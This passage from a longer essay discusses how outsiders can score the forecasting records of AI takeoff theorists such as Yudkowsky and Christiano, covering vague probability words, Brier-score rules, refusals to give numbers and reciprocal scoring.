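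The growing agreement that Ngo cites is weaker evidence than he suggests, because many members of that community learned about AI from Yudkowsky or from people he influenced. By Goldman's calculation, their agreement counts only to the extent that they would have rejected Yudkowsky's arguments if the arguments had been wrong. Ngo is right that pioneers can be expected to make errors, which makes those errors forgivable, but this doesn't show that a pioneer's current figures are accurate. Ngo also thought there was a good case that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident.

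Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano are all original thinkers about takeoff. If originality is a reason to consider a theorist's arguments carefully, it applies to all three, so it can't be a reason to favor one over the others.

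## How to penalise vague claims

Neither scored forecasts nor arguments clearly favour one camp. Most of the theorists' own predictions remain unscored because they use words such as "probably" or "sooner than people think" instead of figures. Ignoring these predictions would discard most of what Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano have written about the future. To score them, an outsider has to decide what the words mean and whose score should suffer when the meaning is unclear.

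### How readers understand "probably"

In March 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had approved the sentence, what odds he had in mind. Kent had meant about 65%, but the official and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the rest of the board, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

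Kent drew up a table that gave common phrases fixed meanings. "Probable" would mean 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" 93%, give or take about 6. He wanted to reserve "possible" for important events whose chances nobody could estimate. One of the colleagues he called "poets" objected that he was giving language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up hope that everyone would accept the table.

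Later experiments suggest that a table of definitions would not have been enough. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. When readers saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the official ranges for those words by 32% on average. Printing the official range in brackets after the phrase raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table raised it only to 39%, and fewer than half the readers clicked on it.

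Readers in that experiment took "likely" to mean about 73% on average, but their answers varied widely. The psychologist Ruth Beyth-Marom found that the middle half of her readers put it between 55% and 85%, according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026). Specialists vary too. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less, possibly because even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to them. Someone who writes about human extinction might use the word in the same way.

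Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, however, reports a survey of intelligence staff who broadly agreed on what "probable" meant, though they disagreed about many other expressions. Several reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that people differ from one another in how they use such words, but that each person is fairly consistent. Other studies contradict this, but if it is roughly true, a scorer should give "probable" the same meaning each time a given writer uses it.

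### What rounding costs

Even if everyone agreed on what each word meant, words would still be less precise than numbers. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured the resulting loss of accuracy with 888,328 numerical forecasts of world events, made by 1,832 people in the tournaments where researchers first identified superforecasters. They sorted the forecasts into bands, replaced each with its band's midpoint, and recalculated the Brier score (the average squared error). The table shows how much worse the scores became on average.

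| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven phrases with official ranges | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40% |
| Three bands (low, moderate or high confidence) | 12% | 236% |
| Two bands ("we judge" that it will or won't happen) | 31% | 562% |

On the median question, rounding forecasts to two bands made superforecasters' scores 142% worse and all forecasters' scores 22% worse. The superforecasters' loss looks so large partly because their original errors were so small. With two bands, a forecast of 95% becomes 75%. If the event happens, the squared error rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625, which is 25 times as much but still a good score.

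The ordinary forecaster loses very little accuracy by using seven phrases with agreed boundaries instead of numbers. The main problem with "probably" in writing about takeoff is therefore that nobody has agreed on its boundaries. Friedman and colleagues assumed that readers know which range each phrase stands for, but Wintle and colleagues found that readers often don't, so the real loss is probably larger.

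The forecasts were for an average of 76 days ahead, so the study can't show how much detail is useful in forecasts about the next few decades. The study also found, as an exception, that rounding slightly improved the median score of forecasters other than superforecasters when they gave very high or very low probabilities. So an outsider has little reason to give a takeoff theorist extra credit for writing "99%" instead of "almost certain".

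### Four rules and one example

Suppose a theorist calls ten events "probable", and six of them happen. He always uses the word in the same sense, but readers know only that it means something between 55% and 85%. If he meant a probability p each time, his Brier score is

0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p² = 0.24 + (p − 0.6)².

His score is 0.24 if he meant 60%, 0.25 if he meant 70%, and 0.3025 if he meant 85%. Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so he did better than that if he meant less than 70% and worse if he meant more. We can't tell from his record which he meant.

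The simplest rule is to leave the ten claims out. This avoids guessing what he meant, but it favours people who predict little. Suppose he also gave a 90% chance to each of two safe events, and both happened. His whole record would then score 0.01, and nobody could tell from the score that he had made ten other claims.

A lenient scorer gives each claim its most favourable reading, here 60%, and gives him 0.24. Under this rule the word always scores at least as well as any number within its range, so no one has a reason to give a number. Someone whose words could mean anything from 0% to 100% would never score worse than 0.25, because the most favourable reading would always match the share of events that happened.

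Scoring becomes even more lenient if the scorer chooses a new reading of "probable" for each event. Reading it as 85% for the six events that happened and 55% for the four that didn't gives a score of about 0.13, which would make the forecaster look good. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, 2012) predicts that forecasters will do something similar from memory, tending to recall after an event that "fair chance" meant a high probability if it happened and a low one if it didn't.

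A strict scorer uses the least favourable reading, 85%, and gives him 0.3025. This reverses the incentive, since any number from 55% to 85% would have scored at least as well as "probable". But a hostile scorer can exploit the rule by stretching the range. Extending it to 95%, for example, would worsen his score to 0.3625. To prevent this, the scorer should take the range from a published survey and fix it before looking at any outcomes.

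The last rule replaces each vague claim with an uninformed baseline. If the baseline is 50%, the theorist scores 0.25. A writer can use this rule to protect his score by giving numbers when he feels safe and words when he doesn't. A theorist who privately meant 85% would have scored 0.3025 with the number, so he gets a better score by being vague, which hides his overconfidence. A well-calibrated forecaster gets no such benefit, because her expected score when she gives a probability p is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25.

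The choice of baseline can also decide the result. If events of the same kind usually happen 30% of the time, a person who knew only this rate would have forecast 30% each time and scored 0.33. The theorist beats this baseline whatever he meant by "probable".

### Letting other readers choose the meaning

A scorer who doesn't want to assume the best or the worst can ask other people what they think a claim means. Lehner and colleagues tested this on 14 political forecasting documents. Several readers estimated the probability each document gave to each event, and the researchers averaged their estimates. People who had not seen the documents judged whether the events had happened.

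The judges could settle 187 of the 237 forecasts in the documents. When two judges both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. The probabilities that readers inferred differed from the actual frequencies by 11 points on average, similar to what other studies found for analysts who gave numbers themselves. The method therefore seems usable, at least for a large set of claims.

It is less reliable for a small set of forecasts. Over all the forecasts, one reader's probabilities averaged 62% and another's 71%. If they also differed by nine points over "probable" in the invented example, they would disagree about whether the theorist had done better than someone who knew nothing.

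A scorer can treat a phrase as a spread of probabilities rather than a single number, as *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) does. If every meaning from 55% to 85% is equally likely, the theorist's expected score is 0.2575. The midpoint, 70%, would score 0.25, and the other 0.0075 comes from the reader's uncertainty about what the theorist meant. The result depends on the assumption that all the meanings are equally likely, so it is less precise than it looks.

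Anyone who uses a language model to read hundreds of old posts needs to check how it interprets probability words against how people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models give these words higher values than people do. In the example, reading the claim as 80% instead of 70% would change the theorist's score from 0.25 to 0.28.

Independent judges are especially useful when the event itself is vague. "General AI will arrive sooner than people think" doesn't specify which people, or when they thought it. The Metaculus median for general AI changed by years during 2022, so the claim could turn out false by July's median and true by September's. A scorer can replace "people" with the median on the day the claim appeared, but must do so for every writer. The claim then means that general AI is more likely than not to arrive before the median date, which could be any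 probability from just over 50% to 100%.

### Easy questions

All four rules reward people for choosing easy questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who considers only events with a 95% chance will have an average error score of about 0.05. One who considers only events with a 60% chance will average 0.24, though she is just as well calibrated and may have told her readers more. Lehner and colleagues noticed the same problem in the documents they studied. The writers had mostly left out obvious forecasts, so their error scores looked poor even though their calibration was good.

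A penalty for vagueness gives theorists even more reason to make safe predictions, because people find it easiest to be precise about things that are nearly certain. Reading vague words in the least favourable way doesn't solve this. If a theorist calls ten safe events "probable" and all ten happen, the least favourable reading is 55%, which still gives him a Brier score of 0.2025, better than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% each time.

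The remedy, as with scores from other subjects, is to compare each forecast with a crowd's or a simple rule's forecast for the same event. This matters especially for gradualists, because "AI will improve somewhat next year" is a safe claim that fits their view. A theorist who expects a sudden jump can also build a record of safe predictions by forecasting that nothing dramatic will happen this year.

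### Penalising the score and not the person

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. According to Friedman and colleagues, the chiefs then told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took as encouraging. The invasion failed. The chiefs' private judgement was reasonable, but their report deserves a poor mark because it misled Kennedy.

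A penalty for vagueness penalises a theorist for missing evidence of what he meant. He may well have had a precise forecast in mind, but he can't show it. If the theorist in the example could produce a note written beforehand that defined "probable" as 60%, the penalty would disappear and his score would be 0.24, even though his ability would be the same.

An outsider who marks down a vague record and then trusts the writer's arguments less because of it has counted the same fault twice. A vague record is no reason to raise someone's influence above where it started, but on its own it is little reason to lower it. Vagueness may come from the habits of a field. American intelligence agencies, for example, have told their analysts to use phrases instead of percentages. But if a writer claims credit for vague predictions after the event, like Jotto999's financial pundit, that is evidence about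 him, because it shows how he treats his own mistakes.

Some people write vaguely because they don't want to seem more confident than they are. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* argues that they should instead give a precise estimate and say separately how easily it might change. A theorist could write "about 60%, but a week's reading might move me to 40% or 80%". A scorer could use the 60%, and a reader would still know how tentative it was.

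### What a vague claim rules out

"Probable" rules out a lot even when its exact meaning is unclear. The next table shows the theorist's score for different numbers of successes out of ten, still taking "probable" to mean somewhere between 55% and 85%.

| Events that happened | Most favourable reading | Least favourable reading | Compared with always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2525 | 0.3725 | Worse on every reading |
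| 6 | 0.24 | 0.3025 | Depends on the reading |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.2325 | Better on every reading |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.2225 | Better on every reading |

With fewer than five successes he would also do worse on every reading, and with more than eight he would do better. Six is the only result where beating 50% depends on what he meant. Leaving out all vague claims would therefore lose information about a theorist who had nine successes, or only two.

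Ten events are still very few. Someone who called ten independent coin tosses "probably heads" would get seven or more right about 17% of the time. The scores are also still too imprecise for a close comparison. With seven successes, the theorist's score could be slightly better or worse than a rival's 0.22.

### One takeoff claim from each camp

These rules apply to two claims that Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about in 2021. Christiano had written that incredibly powerful AI would emerge when "crazy stuff is already happening", and that "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky wrote that he expected "world GDP to stay on trend up until the world ends abruptly". Kent wanted intelligence analysts to use "we expect" to mean the same as "probably", so a scorer can fairly give both claims a range of 55% to 85%.

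If a claim comes true, its squared error is 0.0225 on the most favourable reading and 0.2025 on the least favourable. If it turns out false, the figures are 0.3025 and 0.7225. The baseline rule gives 0.25 either way. But the scorer must first decide whether each claim came true, and the wording makes that easy to dispute.

If world output grew 6% a year for three years, protests about AI filled several capitals, and an AI then took over the world in a week, a generous judge would say both men were right. Protests are fairly crazy, and 6% is close to the 5% that Yudkowsky expected. Both would score 0.0225. A strict judge would say both were wrong, because many people stayed calm and 6% is about twice the usual rate. Both would score 0.7225. Leaving the claims out, or replacing them with the baseline, also produces a tie. One man can win only if the judge reads his claim generously and the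 other's strictly, as an admirer might without noticing.

Yudkowsky complained that statements like Christiano's often turn out "true, but not the way the person visualized them". He pointed out that the world had in a sense been freaking out about covid, while governments carried on at a leisurely pace. The complaint is fair, but it applies equally to the phrase "on trend".

Some outcomes would still falsify one claim but not the other. If output grew 19% a year for four years while people were still around to measure it, Yudkowsky's claim would be false on any reasonable reading. If an AI took over while output was growing 3% a year and the public was paying little attention, Christiano's would be. A reader can therefore learn from the claims which of these extremes each man considers unlikely.

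Christiano's output-doubling forecast is a precise version of his vaguer claim, so an outsider should score only the forecast. Scoring both would count the same opinion twice. Yudkowsky could make his claim just as easy to score by naming the highest growth rate he would accept as "on trend" and a probability that growth will stay below it.

### Choosing a rule

Outsiders should read a theorist's vague claims in the way that least supports the conclusion they want to draw. That means using the least favourable reading to argue that his record is good, and the most favourable to argue that it is bad. A conclusion that holds under that reading doesn't depend on guesses about what he meant. Six successes out of ten support neither conclusion under this rule, so nobody should praise or criticise him on that evidence.

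When someone wants recognition as a forecaster, it is better to leave vague claims out of their score and publish how many were omitted beside it. Readers would interpret "0.12 from 8 forecasts, with 90 claims left out" very differently from "0.12" alone.

An outsider deciding how much influence to give several theorists should usually replace vague claims with the baseline, so that those claims neither help nor harm anyone. For old statements, there is little danger that writers were vague to protect themselves from a bad score, because nobody writing in 2008 knew how an outsider would score them today. If a theorist's vague claims nearly all came true, or nearly all failed, the outsider should look at them separately, because the baseline would hide that pattern.

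Scoring vague words by their least favourable reading works best for future forecasts, if the organiser announces the rule and the range of probabilities for each word in advance. Forecasters who dislike the rule can avoid it by giving a number.

When a claim's outcome is still unknown, asking the writer for a probability is better than any of these rules. The writer can put the figure in brackets after a word like "likely", the format that helped readers most in the experiment by Wintle and colleagues. It is too late to ask once the outcome is known, because knowing it may change the writer's answer.

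## What a refusal to give numbers shows

Some theorists decline to give probabilities, and critics often conclude that these theorists have nothing definite to say. In the takeoff debate, critics usually make this complaint about Yudkowsky, because he and Christiano spent several days in September 2021 looking for disagreements to bet on and found almost none.

### The search for bets

The search grew out of an argument about who had been surprised by events. Yudkowsky said that people who think like Christiano are repeatedly caught out, and his main example was AlphaGo. Christiano thought this was nonsense and offered to bet on the economic value of language models in two, five or ten years, their test scores, wages in various industries, the price of computing, or anything else Yudkowsky chose. Ajeya Cotra, who was also in the conversation, pressed Yudkowsky for an event before 2030 on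 which he would strongly disagree with superforecasters. He answered that he didn't know much about the period before the end, and later said, "I don't think I know numbers."

We can learn little about Yudkowsky's or Christiano's foresight from AlphaGo's 2016 win over the champion Lee Sedol. Superforecasters had given AlphaGo a 20% chance of winning, and Yudkowsky had not disagreed with them. When he asked whether Christiano had predicted the win, Christiano could only offer to search his old comments.

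Christiano and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing a bet when they discussed mathematics. Christiano gave a one in three chance that an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, before world output was growing by a sustained 7% a year. He guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90%. But Yudkowsky was confident only that the growth would not come first. He put the chance of a proof before the world ended at perhaps 65% if the end was more than about five years away, and 40% if it was sooner, because people might not get round to it in time. Christiano then said that an early proof wouldn't surprise him much either.

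Another promising subject was the size of single discoveries. Christiano said that within a few years he would be very surprised if one clever idea helped an AI system more than quadrupling its computing budget would. By Christiano's reading of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models, the transformer was worth about a hundredfold increase in computing for translation between English and German, and a tenfold increase for English and French. Yudkowsky expected more discoveries of that size, but they still had to decide which measurements would count and how much work could go into an idea before it stopped being a single clever one.

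After their conversations were published, Christiano and Yudkowsky found that they disagreed about romantic chatbots, but neither gave a probability. Christiano would have been pretty surprised if the chatbots earned $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion. Yudkowsky had the impression that the chatbots would reach $1 billion before self-driving cars could go everywhere, but he worried that cars confined to a few places might earn $10 billion first. He also thought the chatbots might already have passed $1 billion in China.

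Yudkowsky gave several numbers when pressed and spent hours looking for more, so it isn't quite right to say that he refused. But hardly any of his numbers differed from Christiano's in a way that events could settle, and the one bet they made, on the mathematics olympiad, concerned a subject that neither considered central.

### How the two men explained it

Yudkowsky thought that both of them would forecast the next few years as superforecasters do, by extending trends. He expected progress to jump above some of those trends, but he couldn't say which, and in 2015 he could not have picked Go as one of them. Cotra therefore suggested a bet on a set of AI tests, which Yudkowsky would win if more than an agreed number improved faster than their trends. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted that they could settle the terms. He also thought that people work to keep a trend going once they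 can measure it, so the jumps he expected would often come where nobody was measuring.

Another, more basic reason was that he found the end of the process easier to foresee than the path to it. One of his defenders compared this to spaceflight, where people could tell from physics that a probe would one day reach the Moon long before they could say when, or what rockets would be able to do in five years.

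The comparison is a good reason not to demand a date for superhuman AI. It gives less support to predictions about takeoff speed, because that speed is part of the path to superhuman AI. Yudkowsky could answer that the last stretch, when AI does the research, is close enough to the end to predict. But a physicist in 1900 could have calculated the speed a Moon probe would need, and nobody has a comparable figure for how quickly AI will improve itself.

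Christiano wasn't surprised that he and Yudkowsky had found so few bets, though he had no clear idea why. In a comment under Jotto999's post about forecasting records, he listed some hazards of betting. Someone who bets quickly knows there are probably objections to their position that they haven't noticed. It is also easier to taunt someone over a lost bet than to boast about a win. Another hazard is adverse selection, because people who accept an offer often know something the person who made it doesn't. He thought there was a good chance that betting would leave both him and Yudkowsky worse off socially.

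Jotto999 added some practical obstacles to betting: the two sides have to agree on a test both consider relevant, then on the odds and the stake, and the loser may not pay. *Bet with Zvi about Omicron*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes about a covid bet, says the two bettors would ideally make enough bets for their records to show who predicted better. Its author doubted this would happen because even one bet takes so much work.

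These difficulties explain a shortage of bets better than a shortage of forecasts. Someone who publishes a probability doesn't need an opponent, a stake or agreement on the odds, though a failed forecast can still be embarrassing.

### The case for a penalty

A theorist who never commits to a number can't be shown to be wrong. Yudkowsky himself expected that one day a lot of messy things would suddenly happen, he would say he hadn't predicted them, and Christiano would say somebody could have. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, concluded that Yudkowsky's view either makes no near-term predictions that differ from the obvious ones or makes only general ones that are hard to bet on. He gave Yudkowsky no credit for trying to find a bet, because an observer can't tell whether someone is really trying or only appearing to. Christiano's readiness to bet made Turner take him much more seriously.

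Yudkowsky made a similar charge against gradualists. He said that after any upheaval somebody will find a chart showing that it was on trend, because "trend lines permit anything". This is a fair complaint about a gradualist who picks the chart afterwards, but not about one who names the chart and the figure beforehand, as Christiano was offering to do.

Giving figures also lets other people correct them. In the same conversations, Christiano first estimated that AlphaGo's successor was five or six years ahead of the earlier trend in computer Go. He then recalculated from playing strength. The new program was about 3,200 rating points above the best of 2012, and programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so that was 16 years' progress in five. After allowing for extra hardware and a biased measurement, he settled on about ten years ahead, and conceded that this was a lot more than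 five. If he had said only that Go progress was "not really a big discontinuity", nobody could have seen that he had moved towards Yudkowsky's view.

Jotto999 argues that uncertainty is a poor excuse for giving no figures, because a person who is very unsure can spread their probabilities widely. Suppose people divide their probability among five possible lengths of takeoff: under a month, a month to a year, one to three years, three to ten years, and longer. Someone with no idea gives each 20%. Their score, the average squared error over the five answers, is 0.16 whatever happens, and lower scores are better. Someone who puts 60% on one answer and 10% on each of the others scores 0.04 if right and 0.24 if wrong. Spreading probabilities evenly therefore prevents both very good and very bad scores, which is appropriate for someone with no idea.

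Christiano asked whether Yudkowsky simply had a very broad distribution over takeoff speeds, and Yudkowsky said "not exactly". Cotra pointed out that Yudkowsky was presenting his view as the more open one, although it was narrower in some ways, since he was more confident than Christiano that very powerful AI would arrive soon. She argued that if his confidence came from a different picture of how AI works, he should also predict something different about the years before it arrived. That doesn't necessarily follow, because two theories can agree about every early observation. But if they do, those observations can't support one theory over the other, and Yudkowsky had been citing them as evidence for his.

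The last argument is about fairness. Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus users for changing their forecasts slowly, but he had no resolved forecasts there. Jotto999 thought that anyone who criticises other people's scored forecasts should publish their own. One commenter added that regular public forecasts would put more of Yudkowsky's reputation at risk than a thousand-dollar bet. Another replied that Metaculus takes a lot of time and had at one point penalised users who didn't keep updating their answers. That is a good reason for a busy person to stay off the site, but attaching one probability to a criticism takes very little time.

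### Beliefs that don't fix a single probability

Some people may decline to give a number because they don't have one. In a comment on Jotto999's post, adamShimi argued that evidence may support some general conclusions without supporting an exact figure. He said that giving one anyway would be like picking one of an equation's many solutions and calling it "the" solution.

Philosophers call a belief that has no single probability an imprecise credence, and usually represent it as a set of probabilities. For example, a reader's credence in a fast takeoff might cover everything from 10% to 80%. This reader sees no reason to prefer any figure in that range, including the midpoint of 45%, though further evidence might narrow it.

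In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), Adam Elga objected to imprecise credences. His argument uses two bets offered one after the other. Adapted to takeoff, the first bet pays $15 if takeoff is slow and costs $10 if it is fast, and the second pays $15 if it is fast and costs $10 if it is slow. Anyone who accepts both gains $5 whatever happens.

A person with a single probability who wants to make money will accept at least one of these bets. The first is worth taking if the chance of a fast takeoff is below 60%, and the second if it is above 40%. For someone whose credence ranges from 10% to 80%, neither bet is clearly worth taking, because the first loses $5 on average if the chance is 80%, and the second loses $7.50 on average if it is 10%. This person may therefore turn down both and miss the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga argued that no plausible rule for making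 decisions with imprecise credences avoids this problem.

Elga anticipated the obvious reply that the person can treat the two offers as a pair and make sure not to refuse both. He said that the first offer is over by the time the second arrives, and that a rational person shouldn't choose differently because of a bet that no longer matters. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele answered in *Should Subjective Probabilities Be Sharp?* (2014) that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's argument assumes too much about what rationality requires.

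Outsiders can judge a takeoff theorist without settling this dispute. If Elga is right, a theorist who thinks clearly could always name a single figure. Even if Bradley and Steele are right and the theorist has no single figure, the theorist can still say "somewhere between 10% and 80%", which usefully rules out near-certainty and near-impossibility. If the ends of that range are rough, the theorist can say so. Imprecise credences can therefore excuse someone from giving an exact probability, but they are a much weaker excuse for giving no estimate.

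### Most experts refuse too

Few experts in any field publish scored forecasts. Economists, historians and biologists earn their reputations in other ways, and people rarely call them evasive for it. Rob Bensinger, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, complained that Jotto999 was holding Yudkowsky to a standard that almost nobody in the field tried to meet. Bensinger thought it would be fine to argue for the standard openly and apply it to everyone.

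Bensinger also thought that the critics had switched standards. When Yudkowsky claimed a good track record, Jotto999 objected that only precise forecasts count. But Jotto999 later shared Garfinkel's list of Yudkowsky's errors, which was just as informal. Bensinger drew a comparison with the chemist Linus Pauling, who made great discoveries and later argued badly for huge doses of vitamin C. It would be odd to leave both out of Pauling's record because he never attached probabilities to them.

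Jotto999 replied that if a person suggests they have been good at anticipating events, it is reasonable to point out what they got wrong, even if nobody can score it. Otherwise no one could question a pundit who avoids numbers. This is right, but the pundit's unscorable successes must count too. An outsider who accepts Yudkowsky's failed nanotechnology prediction as informal evidence should also accept his early recognition that AI would matter.

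Bensinger wished that people had attached rough probabilities to their claims around 2010, because "unlikely" could mean 30% or 0.1%. But he guessed that even a hundred forecasts of AI test results from each leading theorist would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well they reason about general AI. He said that he and Yudkowsky would change their minds considerably if somebody predicted machine learning progress extraordinarily well for years, because they believe that progress is hard to predict. The 1% to 10% estimate is a guess, but it has some support from Epoch AI, which found that people who expected AGI early and people who expected it late differed little in the accuracy of their one-year forecasts.

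This complaint can apply to gradualists too. Hanson attached no probabilities to the 2008 predictions that the later audit assessed. Anyone who trusts Yudkowsky less for leaving out numbers in that debate has to trust Hanson less by the same amount, which leaves their relative standing unchanged.

### How much a refusal should count

A refusal counts against a theorist only if unreliable theorists refuse more often than reliable ones, and how much it counts depends on how often each group refuses. In the invented figures below, an outsider initially thinks a theorist is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable.

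| Reliable theorists who refuse | Unreliable theorists who refuse | Chance of being reliable after refusing | Chance after giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 17% | 64% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |
| 95% | 98% | 49% | 71% |

The 43% in the middle row is 0.6 divided by 0.6 + 0.8. A refusal there counts slightly against a theorist. In the top row, where nine out of ten reliable theorists give numbers, it counts heavily. In the bottom row almost everyone refuses, so a refusal is almost no evidence either way, but a theorist who does give numbers deserves some credit.

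An outsider can't observe how often reliable theorists refuse to give numbers without already knowing which theorists are reliable. It is easier to count how many theorists refuse overall, and that share limits how much a refusal should lower trust. If half of all theorists are reliable and 90% of all theorists refuse, then at least 80% of the reliable ones must refuse, even if every unreliable one does. The probability that a theorist who refuses is reliable is therefore at least 0.8/(0.8 + 1), or about 44%. If only half of theorists refuse, that probability could be zero, because those who refuse might all be unreliable.

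In 2008 hardly anyone who wrote about takeoff gave probabilities, so refusing to give them showed little about a theorist. Numbers are more common now. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish their medians for the length of takeoff, and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel regularly gives figures for AGI. A theorist who declines today departs further from what colleagues do, and an outsider can reasonably hold that against them a little more than in 2008.

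A theorist who refuses to give numbers after being offered a range, a set of tests or a choice of topic looks worse than one who was never asked. Yudkowsky had all these offers, which counts somewhat against him, though he also had the longest published conversation about why it was hard to find a bet. Most theorists have never had to explain this in public, and might have done no better.

### Refusing while claiming a better record

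Declining to forecast is modest on its own, but it is harder to defend when the same person says that events have favoured their way of thinking. In the comments on the 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky claimed that he had done better than Hanson in their debate. He named Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, as others who had made bold and correct predictions about AI. He suggested that Christiano could start building such a record by saying what he expected in the next five years.

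Christiano objected that if he and Yudkowsky would have made the same forecasts about everything so far, neither has a better record. If their forecasts would have differed, Yudkowsky should be able to find a difference to bet on. Christiano was willing to compare arguments or make bets, but not to have his reasoning dismissed because of a record that didn't exist. He also admitted that it might be best for them to agree to disagree, and that in that case he had been wrong to claim the high ground himself.

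A theorist who refuses to give numbers and also claims a superior record can lose much more trust than one who only refuses. Suppose the refusal has lowered the outsider's figure to 43%, as in the middle row of the table. Suppose also that among those who refuse, 10% of the reliable theorists and 30% of the unreliable ones claim a superior record. Hearing the claim then lowers the figure to 20%. These rates are also invented, but people with poor judgement are probably more inclined to claim successes that nobody can check.

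An outsider should first check that the theorist made the claim. Jotto999 wrote a post accusing Yudkowsky of claiming a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo objected that the post's quotations didn't support this, and Jotto999 changed "claimed" to "implied". Kokotajlo thought Yudkowsky was saying that he reasoned better about AI than Metaculus users did, which is different from claiming to have outscored them.

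Christiano also claimed to be better, telling Yudkowsky that his own way of reasoning about the future was "just better in general" and that he would win whatever they bet on. He then lost the only bet that has been settled. His claim was at least as bold as Yudkowsky's, but he had offered to test it by betting, so an outsider can mark him down for being wrong without also marking him down for evasion.

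### What to ask for instead of a date

Most theorists can't name the year takeoff will begin and may refuse if asked to. A range is easier to give. A theorist might say there is a 10% chance of takeoff beginning before 2030, 50% before 2045 and 90% before 2100. For the length of takeoff, the outsider can ask for a percentage for each of the five categories used above.

If a theorist doesn't give a figure, other people may attribute one to them. During the September conversations, Cotra attributed to Yudkowsky the view that there was more than a two in three chance of doom by 2030. According to a later note in the published text, he had never predicted this, and the figure came from a misunderstanding of something he had said. Even a very wide range from Yudkowsky himself would have been a better guide to his view.

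**Forecasts that depend on an earlier event** don't require a theorist to say when that event will happen. Christiano suggested measuring how long any given AI would take to improve itself to a superhuman level without help. He guessed that this time might halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so on his guess the two-year AI would arrive about 13 years before the two-hour AI and would have finished improving itself long before the two-hour AI existed. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year AI would come first, but he didn't accept that it would come more than two years earlier. An outsider could ask any theorist how likely the gap is to exceed two years, without asking when either AI will be built.

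Nobody can score that question until takeoff is close, so it helps to ask for forecasts with conditions that may be met sooner. A theorist could forecast how far ahead of its rivals the leading company will be a year after AI starts writing nearly all of its code. If the condition is never met, the forecast isn't scored. Conditional forecasts can also expose inconsistency immediately. Suppose a theorist gives fast takeoff a 60% chance if one company gets six months ahead and 20% if none does, and puts the chance of such a lead at 25%. The overall chance must then be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, or 30%, so an overall forecast of 70% would contradict the theorist's other numbers.

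**Observations that would change a theorist's mind** are useful even if the theorist dislikes forecasting, and Yudkowsky gave some. He said an observer should weakly start to favour Christiano's view once spending on a single general AI project passed $50 billion, and that at $10 trillion the evidence would favour it by perhaps 20 to 1. That would raise a 50% prior to about 95%. He complained that he had no way to win if these events didn't happen soon, since Christiano's view didn't require them to.

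Christiano, in turn, said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if AI seemed able to do far more than people were using it for, or if it could replace human programmers while investment in improving it stayed small. A single demonstration that created ten times as much value as DeepMind had spent on research would also count. He admitted that most of these signs would be hard to define precisely. An outsider can still watch for them, and a later reader can check whether he changed his mind when he said he would.

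Yudkowsky also proposed a less formal exercise, in which each man would say roughly what he expected from AI over the next three years and somebody would review the results afterwards. If one man endorsed the other's prediction at the time, its success would count for neither. This rule is worth copying because it stops either side from later claiming credit for something both expected.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to score people on questions that nobody can settle in time. The organiser asks a group of skilled forecasters for their probabilities and takes the median. Other participants try to predict that median without seeing it, and score better the closer they get. If the group's median for a fast takeoff is 20%, a participant who predicted 25% has a squared error of 0.0025, and one who predicted 60% has 0.16. Two skilled groups can also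 predict each other's medians. Since neither can see what the other is doing, the best strategy is usually to work out what careful people would conclude from the evidence.

In their first experiment, the researchers used questions whose answers they could check. People rewarded for predicting skilled forecasters' answers were about as accurate as people rewarded for predicting the events themselves. In the second, separate groups of skilled forecasters estimated how different policies would affect covid deaths. Nobody can observe these effects directly, because only one set of policies is ever tried. The groups reached similar answers, which suggests the method is consistent, but groups that have read the same studies may also make the same mistakes. The existential-risk tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions too far in the future to settle, and its participants still disagreed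 widely about AI.

The method rewards agreement with the skilled group even when the group is wrong. In 2022 the superforecasters' median probability that an AI would win olympiad gold by July 2025 was 2.3%. If Yudkowsky and Christiano had entered their own probabilities as predictions of that median, Christiano's 8% would have had a squared error of about 0.003 and Yudkowsky's 16% about 0.019. Christiano would have scored much better, even though the actual result favoured Yudkowsky.

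An organiser can reduce this problem by asking each theorist for both their own probability and their prediction of the group's. Yudkowsky could then have entered 16% as his own view and 3% as his guess about the superforecasters, without being penalised for disagreeing. A theorist who predicts the group accurately and still disagrees with it at least understands how informed people see the question. One who expects the group to say 60% when it says 20% may have misjudged how convincing their own arguments are.

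## Turning the evidence into weights and a decision

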